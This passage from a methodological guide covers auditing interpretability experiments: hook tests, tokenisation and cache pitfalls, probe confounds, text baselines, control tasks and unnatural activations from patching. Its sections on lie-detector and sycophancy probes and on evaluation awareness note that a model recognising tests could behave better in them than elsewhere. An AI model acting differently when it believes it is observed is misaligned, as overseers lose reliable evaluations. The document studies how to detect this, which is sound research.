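
If the logits change, the hook is doing something besides the intended edit, such as converting the numbers to another format or writing them back in the wrong order. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, ran a simpler version of this test on a model that judges earthquake damage from photographs. With the intervention strength set to zero, the logits were bit-for-bit identical with and without hooks. At that setting, however, Zhou's hooks return the original tensor (the array of activations) without doing any computation on it, so the result shows that installing the hooks doesn't change the logits but doesn't test the arithmetic of the edit. Writing an activation back over itself, as in the pseudocode, at least tests the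 write step.

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the activation even when no feature has been edited. The usual solution is to decode the features before and after the edit and add only the difference to the original activation, so that an edit that changes no features leaves the activation exactly as it was.

### An edit too large to miss

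A hook that never fires passes the previous test perfectly. The next test therefore makes an edit so drastic that the output has to change:

```
other = record(unrelated_tokens, site)
big   = run(tokens, hook = write(other, site))
assert max_abs(big - base) > 100 * noise
assert hook_count == 1
```

Here `noise` is the largest difference between two unedited runs, with a small floor in case they are identical. One common cause of failure is an edit that the hook computes and then throws away. In PyTorch, the software underneath nearly all of these tools, the difference can come down to one word:

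```
def lost(module, input, output):
    output = output + v               # makes a new tensor, which nobody uses

def kept(module, input, output):
    return output + v                 # replaces the module's output
```

According to PyTorch's current documentation, a value that the hook returns replaces the module's output. The first function returns nothing, so the model uses the original output. However, `output += v` would normally work even without a return, because it overwrites the numbers in the existing tensor. An older page, PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook*, explains that changing the input in the same way does not affect the module's calculation, because the hook runs after that calculation has finished.

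A library update can also break a working hook. Since version 4.54 of *transformers*, the layers of Qwen and Llama models return a plain tensor instead of a tuple whose first item was that tensor. Code that uses `output[0]` to get the tensor now gets the activations for only the first prompt in the batch. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

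For the drastic edit, replacing the activation with one from an unrelated text is a better choice than multiplying the whole residual stream by ten. The next normalisation divides out the factor of ten, and after the last layer the multiplication changes practically nothing. The edit must also be at a site that can affect the output the team measures. After the final attention layer, for instance, information can no longer move between positions, so an edit to an early token there cannot affect the prediction at the last token, even if the hook works.

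*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tests both a zero edit and a real one on an image generator. A hundred images made with the hooks installed but switched off matched the originals pixel for pixel, and the active edit clearly changed them. In the same paper, changing only the random seed moved a standard measure of distance between sets of images by about 115, while the edits moved it by 432 to 996. Without a measurement of the seed noise, a reader could mistake a shift of 115 for a large effect.

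### Everything before the edit must stay the same

A large effect on the output proves that the hook changed something, but not that it changed the right thing. The network's structure helps here. Layers run in order, and a language model of this kind can only look back at earlier tokens, so an edit at layer 12 and position 7 cannot reach any earlier layer or any earlier position:

```
a = record_everything(tokens)
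b = record_everything(tokens, hook = write(other, layer=12, position=7))
assert a == b   in layers before 12
assert a == b   at positions before 7, in all layers
assert a != b   in layer 12 at position 7, and nowhere else in that layer
```

If something upstream differs, the hook sits too early, it writes to more positions than intended, or a hook from a previous experiment is still attached. Some hardware adds small differences between identical runs, in which case "equal" has to mean "equal within the noise". *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) handles this well in a related test of a model that reads text byte by byte. The test keeps the beginning of a text and changes every later byte. The logits for the shared beginning may move by at most 0.00001, and the same limit applies when an unmodified text is run twice. The later logits have to change substantially, which confirms that the new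 bytes had an effect.

None of this catches a hook that reads from the wrong point. Most current models normalise the stream before a block reads it, but the OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models normalise what the block writes:

$$x + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x)) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad x + \text{Norm}(\text{Attn}(x)).$$

A hook on the attention module's output captures a vector that looks the same in OLMo as in the usual design, but OLMo normalises it before adding it to the residual stream, while the usual design adds it directly. When Reblitz-Richardson calculated each head's contribution to the stream without this normalisation, the result was about three times the true amount.

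The check is whether the contributions assigned to the heads add up to what the attention layer added to the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson stresses that the check must fail when the total is too high as well as when it is too low, because a rule such as "the heads must account for at least 90%" would accept 300%.

### Edits that repeat at every generated token

When the model writes an answer, it first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called the prefill, and caches the intermediate results that later tokens will need. It then processes one new token per pass. A hook runs in every pass, so an edit meant for the prompt can also apply to each token of the answer.

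Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, had to deal with this when patching prompt activations into Qwen3 models and letting them write up to 4,096 tokens. The hook checks the length of its input and leaves single tokens alone:

```
def hook(module, input, output):
    if n_positions(output) == 1:      # a generated token
        return output
    return patch(output)
```

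Without those two lines, the hook would have pasted stored prompt activations over every token of the answer, and a change in the answer would have been weak evidence about the prompt. Zhou's damage study deliberately steers during both the prompt and the answer, using a tracker that records which phase the model is in. Either choice can be right, but they test different claims, so the register has to specify one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* compares the two directly. In one condition, it keeps the hook active while the model answers a question about its own computation, and in the other, it removes the hook before the question begins.

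The length check can miss a misplaced edit when the cache is off, because the model then reprocesses the whole text for each new token and the input is never one token long. An edit tied to position 7 still lands on position 7, as it should, but an edit tied to "the last position" hits each new token in turn. Running the same edit with and without the cache exposes the problem, since both should give the same logits within the tolerance. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison before generating any text. For one kind of edit, it switches off the model's usual cache and uses a log to confirm that the cache is off.

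### Padding, start tokens and chat templates

A hook can work correctly and still act on the wrong token. When software batches prompts, it fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. Padding on the right makes the last position of a short prompt a padding token, while padding on the left shifts every word by the number of padding tokens. Many models also expect a special start token, and some libraries add one by default, which shifts everything by one more position. According to TransformerLens, these settings vary between models even within one architecture, so copying them from a related model isn't safe.

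A chat template wraps the user's message in markers that show who is speaking, and these markers can change with the settings. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, and Senthil Kumar compared runs with this switched on and off. Switching it off adds an empty reasoning block after the user's message. Senthil Kumar confirmed that the message itself stays in the same position for all 541 prompts and every model size in the patching experiment, so patching it position by position was sound. However, the last token of the prompt differs between the two settings, so comparing activations there would not separate the effect of the reasoning mode from the effect of the token.

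Reading activations just one token too late can produce a false result. Zhou trained probes on the damage model's activations to predict which of four emotion classes human annotators had assigned to a photograph. At the last token of the prompt, a probe on layer 0 scored 0.250, which is chance, as expected before any attention has taken place. At the first token of the answer, it scored 0.661. This would have looked like early emotion recognition, but the probe was only reading what the model had already written, because that token is part of its answer.

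Two quick checks cover most of these faults:

```
alone  = run(prompt)
padded = run(batch_with_longer_prompts)[prompt]
assert close(alone.last_real_token, padded.last_real_token)

print(text_of(tokens_at_hooked_positions))
```

The second relies on a person reading the words. For patching between two prompts, the printout should show the tokens from both side by side. This would have made the unequal prompts that misled Eftekharizadeh obvious.

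Zavattari and colleagues automated part of this in the over-asking study. The code that ran the agent and the code that measured its activations had to split each prompt into the same tokens, or the run produced no data. An outside reviewer noticed that the team had stored the text of the conversations but not the original tokens, so the check compared two reconstructions with each other. The harness (the code that runs the experiments) now stores the tokens too.

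### Different prompts must give different activations

The fifth test looks almost too simple to bother with:

```
x = record(prompt_A, site)
y = record(prompt_B, site)
assert max_abs(x - y) > noise
```

Zavattari and colleagues' first copy of OLMo-3 produced bit-for-bit identical activations at the last token for every prompt, because the code that converted the model had left one of its attention weights unfilled. In a chat model, the last token is a formatting marker that is the same in every prompt, and only attention can bring information about the rest of the prompt to that position. With attention broken, the activations there could not vary with the prompt.

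It is also useful to test that activations match where the inputs do. In Zavattari and colleagues' paired prompts, only the workspace after the instruction differs. The two sets of activations must therefore be identical up to the end of the instruction. A probe trained on that stretch to tell the two prompts in a pair apart must score at chance, and if it does better, there is a bug.

### The unedited model must behave as before

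The last test runs the model without any edit, through the same code that will evaluate the edited versions, and compares the result with the behaviour that the team recorded at the start:

```
for prompt in recorded_prompts:
    assert generate(prompt) == recorded_reply[prompt]
```

This strict form works if the model always picks its most probable next token, because the same prompt should then give the same reply. Zhou generated eight separate baselines, and each of the 65 buildings got the same prediction in all eight.

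Zavattari and colleagues used a looser version of this check. On new requests, they checked that the unedited model over-asked about as often as it had during collection. After they repaired a bug, the two rates agreed within 8 percentage points in all 13 comparisons. With 300 clear requests at collection, about 100 at evaluation and an over-asking rate near 88%, chance alone would keep the gap within about 7.5 points in 95% of comparisons. The check can therefore find a badly broken baseline, but a bug that shifted the rate by three points would go unnoticed. Rerunning some of the original prompts and comparing the replies exactly would have been a more sensitive test and taken little extra work.

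### The five harness bugs of the over-asking study

Zavattari and colleagues published a list of the bugs in their harness, together with what exposed each of them, which few papers do.

| Bug | What exposed it | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 loaded with an unfilled attention weight | the test that different prompts give different activations | probes and patches on meaningless activations |
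| Replies ran on past the end of the agent's turn | the comparison of the unedited model with its recorded behaviour | every edit looks better than it is |
| The SAE received processed activations instead of raw ones | a high error score led to an audit, and reading found the cause | not measured |
| A model stayed on the processor instead of the graphics card | an error message on loading | lost time |
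| The unedited model stayed in memory during the next evaluation | the program ran out of memory | lost time |

The team says the first two bugs would have produced a false conclusion. In the second, the program did not stop at the marker that ends a turn, so the word that opens the next turn was added to the agent's reply. "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user", and the harness misread it. This made the unedited model look worse than it was and every edit look better by comparison. The team acknowledges that the bug favoured its own method.

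The SAE bug is the most instructive of the five because the score that led the team to suspect a problem was useless for diagnosing it. The team was feeding gemma's activations into a public SAE trained on raw values, but its own software had processed the model's weights. The reconstruction error was 8.65, far too high, and fixing the bug only lowered it to 8.58. This score divides the error by how much the activations vary between episodes. Because the prompts come in nearly identical pairs, that variation is tiny, and the score is huge with or without the bug. Someone had to find the mismatch by reading. The team then switched to measuring the error relative to the size of the activations, which gave 0.18. It would also have helped to test the SAE first on ordinary, varied text, where the original score would have been informative.

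### Wrapping the model instead of rewriting it

The team brought OLMo-3 back into the study by wrapping HuggingFace's own code instead of rebuilding the model. Dumas designed nnterp to work this way. The library leaves the HuggingFace model unchanged and adds a common set of names, so that `layers_output[5]` means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. This avoids errors in rewritten layers and leaves the weights raw. Dumas presents nnterp as a middle way between TransformerLens, which at the time rewrote each architecture by hand, and direct use of HuggingFace's code, where names and formats vary. TransformerLens 3.0 also keeps the original weights by default, so the two libraries are now more similar than they were in Dumas's comparison.

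The more useful difference for an audit is that nnterp runs tests whenever it loads a model. It checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers does not let information flow backwards from later tokens. These checks caught the change from tuples to tensors on the day it came out. Dumas calls them sanity checks, not guarantees, and warns that subtle bugs may remain, for example in the attention-weight hooks, which depend on variable names inside HuggingFace's code. The library also cannot check whether a researcher edited the intended token, so the team still has to test positions, templates and baseline behaviour.

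### What passing the tests leaves open

The tests cover only the sites and prompts used in them. A hook that works at layer 12 may fail at the last layer, where some libraries apply an extra normalisation before returning the result, and a template that works for short questions may cut off long ones. The code after the hook also needs its own tests, because neither the misread replies nor the misleading SAE score came from a faulty hook.

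Correct code can also produce results that look like a bug in the hook. Reblitz-Richardson found that when a model's answer is already as certain as it can get, patching gives effects whose sign varies from case to case. This happens because the measured quantity has no room left to change, but looking for a bug in the hook could take a team days.

A hook writes whatever activation it receives, so all six tests still pass if the model would never produce that activation, or if any other activation would have had the same effect. They would also have passed for Zavattari and colleagues' re-asking agents, whose fault was in the prompt.

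## Prompt experiments that separate the claimed variable from the wording

If a team trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and the false ones in its prompt set happen to be longer, the probe can score well from length alone. Activations carry information about many properties of a prompt besides the variable being studied, such as its words, their positions, its length and whether it is laid out as a multiple-choice question. If one of these properties varies with the variable throughout the prompt set, it is a confound, and a probe, feature or direction can track it while appearing to track the variable. Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because they have the same confound.

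### A feature for "cryptographic keys"

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi published an audit of GPT-2 small that shows how convincing a confound can look. They searched for SAE features at layer 8 that fire differently when the model fails at IOI. A program generated 300 sentences from four templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects that one person hands to another, such as "a drink" or "the keys". GPT-2 small got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each feature, they compared the average activation on failures and successes using Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 is a large effect.

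Feature 17,491 had a $d$ of 2.93, with an average activation of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. These figures and the feature's label suggest a simple explanation in which GPT-2 small mixes up door keys with encryption keys, which disrupts the copying of names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they first interpreted the result this way.

Sorting the prompts by object spoils the story. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, which are exactly the numbers of "keys" sentences that failed and succeeded. It behaves like a detector for the word. In fact, a rule that never looks inside the model does just as well. If we predict failure whenever the prompt contains "keys", we catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of the 239 successes. The usual score for such predictions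 is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen success (ties count half). For this rule it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{42}{61} + \tfrac{236}{239}\right) \approx 0.838,$$

and the feature on its own scored 0.839.

The reason GPT-2 small fails on these sentences is unknown. The audit's strict scoring may explain the failures, because "gave the keys to" often continues with "the car" or "the house" instead of a name. Comparing the logits of the two names on the 45 sentences would show whether the model ranks the wrong name higher.

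#### Three controls

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first ablated the feature, subtracting its contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 "keys" sentences. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct sentences to two.

This counts against the simplest causal explanation, but a single ablation doesn't rule out several others. The ten strongest features all had a $d$ between 2.66 and 2.93, so others probably track "keys" too and could have the same effect without feature 17,491. The damage may also happen before layer 8. Accuracy is a coarse measure, since the right name could gain a lot of probability without coming first. Ablation also only tests whether the feature is necessary for the failures. Testing whether it is sufficient would require switching it on in sentences about a book or a ball and checking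 whether the model starts to fail.

For the second control, they trained a classifier to predict failure from the 100 strongest features. It scored 0.927, compared with 0.929 for the probe on the raw residual stream, so the SAE made the signal easier to name but did not improve prediction.

The third control repeated the audit on sentences from five random seeds. The "keys" sentences failed 75 to 93% of the time in every run, but the top feature varied. It was feature 7,536 in two runs, and features 17,491, 10,960 and 19,149 in one run each. All four were in the original top ten. The word's effect on behaviour is therefore stable, but which feature ranks first depends on the sample.

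#### Ranking the features before cross-validation

The score of 0.927 may be a little too high. In five-fold cross-validation, a classifier trains on four fifths of the prompts and predicts the rest, with a different fifth held out each time. The test is fair only if the features are also chosen using only the training prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe a "fixed" set of top features, and their list of the strongest ones comes from all 300 prompts. They probably ranked the features once, before splitting the data, in which case the test prompts influenced the selection.

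This mistake can produce a good score even when no feature is related to failure. With 61 failures and 239 successes, the $d$ of an unrelated feature has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/61 + 1/239} \approx 0.14$. If the activations vary roughly like normal noise, the strongest of 24,576 unrelated features would reach about 0.6 by chance, and a classifier built on the top hundred would seem to predict failure well. Here the leak probably made little difference, because 105 features exceeded 0.8. The comparison is also safe from the leak, because neither the raw activations nor the full set of features, which scored 0.933, involved any ranking. A leak could only have favoured the top 100 features, and they still did no better than the other two.

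### Results by word and by template

A more serious problem with the classifiers is that the "keys" sentences are spread over all five folds. A classifier can learn from four fifths of the data that "keys" predicts failure, then recognise the word in the remaining fifth. These random splits don't show whether it has learned anything else.

Breaking down the results by word and template before examining the model's internals would have exposed the problem. The overall accuracy of 79.7% was an average over eight objects that researchers had treated as interchangeable, but whose failure rates ranged from 0 to 93%. The template made little difference, with accuracy always within four points of the overall rate. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the "keys" sentences and repeated the search, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5 and the largest $d$ from 2.93 to about 1.40. Little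 remains of the original finding, although the fall in the number of significant features partly reflects the smaller sample, since the search had less power with only 19 failures left.

The training and test sets should also differ in wording. In the IOI case, the team could train on seven objects and test on the eighth, or train on three templates and test on the fourth. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) applies the same idea to probes that distinguish clean from corrupted versions of the same problem. The corrupted value can differ from the original in its digits, units or length, so the probe might rely on those differences. The paper therefore leaves one type of error at a time out of the training set and tests the probe on that type.

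Changing the template can reveal weaknesses in truth probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception, and finds that they differ mainly in the make-up of their training data. One truth probe, trained on bare factual statements with no chat template, can struggle in a chat. Testing it on more held-out bare statements would not have revealed this.

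### Pairs that differ only in the variable

The most direct way to remove confounds is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the variable being tested. Zavattari and colleagues do this in their over-asking study. In one prompt, the workspace holds a single draft for Sam, and in the other, it holds several that fit. The software compares the two finished prompts and will not run if they differ anywhere outside the lines that list the items.

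The pairing also allows the team's earlier check, in which a probe for ambiguity must score at chance at the last token of the instruction. As a second check, the team trained its probes on labels shuffled five different ways and required their average score to be at chance.

Pairing controls for wording only in the comparison for which the team built the pairs. The probe for ambiguity compares the two members of each pair, so the instruction can't help the probe tell them apart. But the probe for asking compares clear requests on which the model asked with different clear requests on which it acted. Those prompts contain different names, attributes and items, any of which might correlate with the model's choice. The team needs a text-only baseline to measure how much these differences matter.

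### A baseline that sees only the text

The baseline is a classifier that predicts the same labels as the probe from the prompt alone. Zavattari and colleagues gave their classifier the words of the prompt, the position of the target item, the attribute values and the number of distracting items. On Qwen, it predicted whether the model would ask with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, while the probe on activations scored close to 1.0. Most of the probe's score could therefore be obtained from the prompt, without the model's activations. They conclude that the probe's accuracy proves little and base their claim on the intervention instead.

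The baseline is usually simpler. It counts the words in each prompt, gives rare words more weight than common ones (TF-IDF) and fits one coefficient per word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label, and reports the margin over the better of the two.

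The text classifier has to be a strong baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests four versions for detecting unsafe prompts, on the same data splits as the probe. They use single words, single words plus pairs of neighbouring words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The character version did best, so it became the baseline, whereas trying only length would have made the probe look better.

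The margins can be small. For probes that detect sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports these figures:

| Model | AUROC from word counts | Lead of the activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The gap in Llama shows that the probe uses something that counting the response's words misses, which could be word order or the user's question. Both are part of the text, so the gap is not enough to support the paper's inference that the activations hold some structure that the text alone does not provide.

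When a probe fails to beat the text baseline, the claim may still be true, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence for it. Everything in the activations comes from the text, so a strong enough text classifier could match any probe. For example, a probe for whether a prompt is in French would never beat a word counter by much, yet a model that answers in French surely represents the language somehow.

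### Control tasks for probes

Even without a confound, a probe can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model older than GPT-2.

To build a control task, they draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and keep it fixed. If "cat" draws "adverb", every "cat" in the training and test sentences counts as an adverb. Nothing about grammar can help with this task. The probe has to identify the word from its activation and remember the tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

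$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the control task shows that the large network could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising words. Its 97.3% is therefore the weakest evidence of the three that ELMo's activations encode grammar. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

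Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On the real task, a linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that this helps the probe. An auditor should therefore be wary when someone singles out a layer because a probe's accuracy peaked there.

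*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the measure on the grounds that real tags depend on context. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. Memorising is therefore the best strategy for the control task but a poor one for grammar, so the two tasks differ in more than their labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe determines the control score. When a random language model replaced the trained one, control accuracy dropped substantially, so the score also depends on how easily the probe can identify each word from the activations.

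Researchers still use the method. Barez and colleagues present it as a baseline in their 2026 survey, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses a random tag per word to test probes on SAE features.

A control task differs from shuffling the labels. After a shuffle, the same word can have one label in training and another in the test, so there is nothing to learn, and a score above chance points to a leak between the two sets. Neither method would have caught the "keys" confound. Shuffling the labels across the 300 sentences would have broken the link between failure and "keys" along with every other link, so the score would have fallen to chance and the confounded classifier would have appeared to pass. A control task with one random label per object would have shown how easily the activations reveal the object, but not whether the classifier used it.

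### Crossing the variable with the format

In nearly all available data, some variables occur with a particular format. In a study of lying, for instance, the model usually lies because the prompt told it to, so a probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) checks this by inserting replies that state nothing true or false. These replies don't differ in honesty, yet the paper's probes still separate them by instruction. One remedy is to vary the instruction and the reply independently, as in an existing training set that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes. Only the final reply then determines whether the model lied, and the system prompt alone doesn't predict it.

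In this crossed design, the team adds the combinations missing from the natural data until the format no longer helps predict the variable. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied it to test awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This ability matters because a model that recognises tests could behave better in them than elsewhere. Researchers usually train the probe on benchmark questions and user chats, but most benchmark questions have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, that chats lack.

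Devbunova therefore assembled four groups of prompts. Benchmark questions and first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats, made up the usual contrast, matched in length. For the first missing combination, another model rewrote user requests as benchmark-style questions. For the second, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning, as casual prompts that belong to a test. The probes read the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This table shows how many prompts each probe classified as a test at layer 24:

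| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications tracked the prompt's format. At every layer reported, it classified nearly all user requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark layout. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so the layout mattered more than the style. Devbunova also had to remove answers that the rewriting model had included in some questions. Before they were removed, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, so the included answers had been hiding part of the confound.

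The second row is weaker evidence for crossed training than it seems, because every deployment prompt in the study began as a ShareGPT message, while the test prompts came from other collections. A probe could therefore do well by recognising ShareGPT's subject matter. The crossed probe classified none of the 920 prompts in two further collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test, even though they contain harmful requests for testing a model's safety. This result fits the suspicion. Testing on a whole collection that was absent from training would be stricter than the random split of the four groups.

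The labels are also debatable. An opening line from MuTual contains little to suggest a test, while most people would think a user's question with four lettered options was a test. The 94.5% shows that the usual probe responds to format. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether "test" refers to where a prompt came from or to what it looks like, and anyone writing a register entry would have to specify which meaning they used.

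### A partial reply

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts to test how well models classify prompts themselves. Over 32 runs, the best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, which is close to guessing. This extends Devbunova's finding from probes to behaviour.

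Nayan and colleagues, however, disagree about probes. They took 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half about recognising test-like prompts and half about recognising ordinary ones, and had a model paraphrase them. The paraphrases cut Gemma's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that Gemma represents test and deployment in a way that survives a change of format, even when its answers do not reflect it.

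A later study, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), casts doubt on that conclusion. Noël trained a word-count classifier on the same 400 SAD items and got an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 from length alone. The classifier could separate the items because the test items are artificial multiple-choice questions, marked by words such as "choice" and "would", while the deployment items are real user requests, marked by words such as "write" and "message". A paraphrase can replace many words and still leave a multiple-choice question recognisable. Training the word-count classifier on the originals and testing it on the same paraphrases as the probe would show how much of the 0.98 comes from the text. Until that is done, Devbunova's reformatted requests are the harder test, since they give a deployment prompt the layout of a test item.

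Nayan and colleagues also found that pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a test-versus-deployment direction at three layers changed its results on three tasks, while random directions did not. This is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but a direction for benchmark format might have the same effect.

### The wording of the contrast

Researchers who use matched pairs still have to choose which words express the variable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, in which one prompt presents a task as a test and the other as a user's request. According to the paper, such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël's experiment gives reason for caution, because different framings produced very different directions even though the task text was identical to the byte.

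Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each test framing with each ordinary-use framing to get 36 contrasts. For each contrast, Noël took the difference between the average activations under the two framings as the direction, and measured how well it separated the SAD items in four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. With the same test framing but three different ordinary-use framings, the correlation between this score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. It was positive for 21 of the 36 contrasts and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within this range.

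Correlations over four models are normally too noisy to interpret, and 36 of them could easily include both signs even if model size had no effect. Noël therefore calculated each contrast's trend on separate halves of the scoring items. The two sets of trends agreed closely (0.874, after adjusting for the smaller samples), so each wording has its own repeatable trend. The directions also varied with the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37.

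More test items cannot fix this, because they all use the same wording. Noël estimates that if the models differ as much as published scores imply, ranking them reliably would take about nine wordings instead of the one used in current practice. That estimate comes from only four models, though OLMo-2, a second family of four, gave a similar figure of ten. For a claim about a single model, an auditor can use a smaller version of the same design by writing several versions of each side of the contrast, testing every combination, and reporting each score rather than only the average.

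## Interventions that produce activations the model never has

Each prompt in a well-matched pair puts the model into a natural state. An intervention mixes the two states, and the mixture may be one that no prompt produces. If so, the output can change through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs, and the change is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

An invented network with two coordinates shows how this happens. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, so that the activation is (1, 1) after a plural noun and (−1, −1) after a singular one. The network computes

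$$y = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where ReLU($z$) is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and it picks a plural verb if $y$ is positive. Because the coordinates agree, the ReLU unit is always 0, and $y$ is simply $x_2$.

If we patch only $x_1$ from the plural run into the singular run, the activation becomes (1, −1), the ReLU unit switches on with value 2, and $y$ rises from −1 to 1. The network then picks a plural verb, as it would if $x_1$ normally carried the noun's number to the output. Yet we could delete both $x_1$ and the ReLU unit without changing the answer to any ordinary input.

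Checking each coordinate separately would not expose the problem, because 1 and −1 are both normal values and only the combination is new. Patching in the opposite direction, with a singular $x_1$ in the plural run, gives (−1, 1), which leaves the unit at 0 and the verb plural. This asymmetry hints at the problem but does not confirm it, because some real mechanisms also work in only one direction.

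*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such combinations are almost unavoidable when researchers patch individual coordinates. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Taking one coordinate from each can give $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. Patching the whole vector avoids it at that site, but the other token positions still hold values from the original run, so later layers may still receive an unnatural mixture.

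### What to put in a component's place

The same issue arises in ablation, where the researcher has to choose a replacement value. The distances in this table are rules of thumb, and an audit should measure them.

| Method | Replacement | Distance from natural activations | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zeros | often large | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
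| Mean ablation | average over a set of prompts | usually smaller, but no prompt may produce the average | Does the task need information that varies between prompts? |
| Gaussian noise | clean activations, put into a run with noisy token embeddings | depends on the noise level | Which activations restore the answer in a disrupted run? |
| Resampled ablation | activation from another prompt | the value is natural, the combination may not be | Does the output depend on what differs between the prompts? |
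| Optimal ablation | the value that disturbs the output least | not controlled | How well can the model do without this component's information? |
| Causal scrubbing | activations from prompts that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | each value is natural, the combination may not be | Does the hypothesis include everything that matters? |

A hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda helps explain causal scrubbing. One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the combination into the prediction "Prize". If that is the whole mechanism, the model should still predict "Prize" when the copied signal comes from a run on "Nobel" plus a random word and the "Peace" signal comes from a run on a random word plus "Peace". If it doesn't, the hypothesis is probably incomplete.

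Liu and Chen (2026) write in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that causal scrubbing resamples activations to keep the test on-distribution, but Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that deliberately create unnatural activations. Both descriptions are partly right, because the resampled activations come from real runs but may never have occurred together.

On the two-coordinate network, most of these methods suggest that $x_1$ matters. Zero ablation turns the singular activation into (0, −1) and switches the unit on. Mean ablation does exactly the same, because the average of 1 and −1 is 0. Resampling produces (1, −1) whenever the replacement comes from a plural run. Causal scrubbing would reject the hypothesis that only $x_2$ matters, because that hypothesis allows any value of $x_1$. Optimal ablation would find that setting $x_1$ to −1 leaves every output unchanged, which is the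 correct result. (Setting it to −50 works equally well, so a constant that does no harm need not be a natural one.)

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a second prompt for most purposes. This tends to keep the model closer to its normal states, so it is a sensible default for an audit if the auditors also check the combinations of activations it creates.

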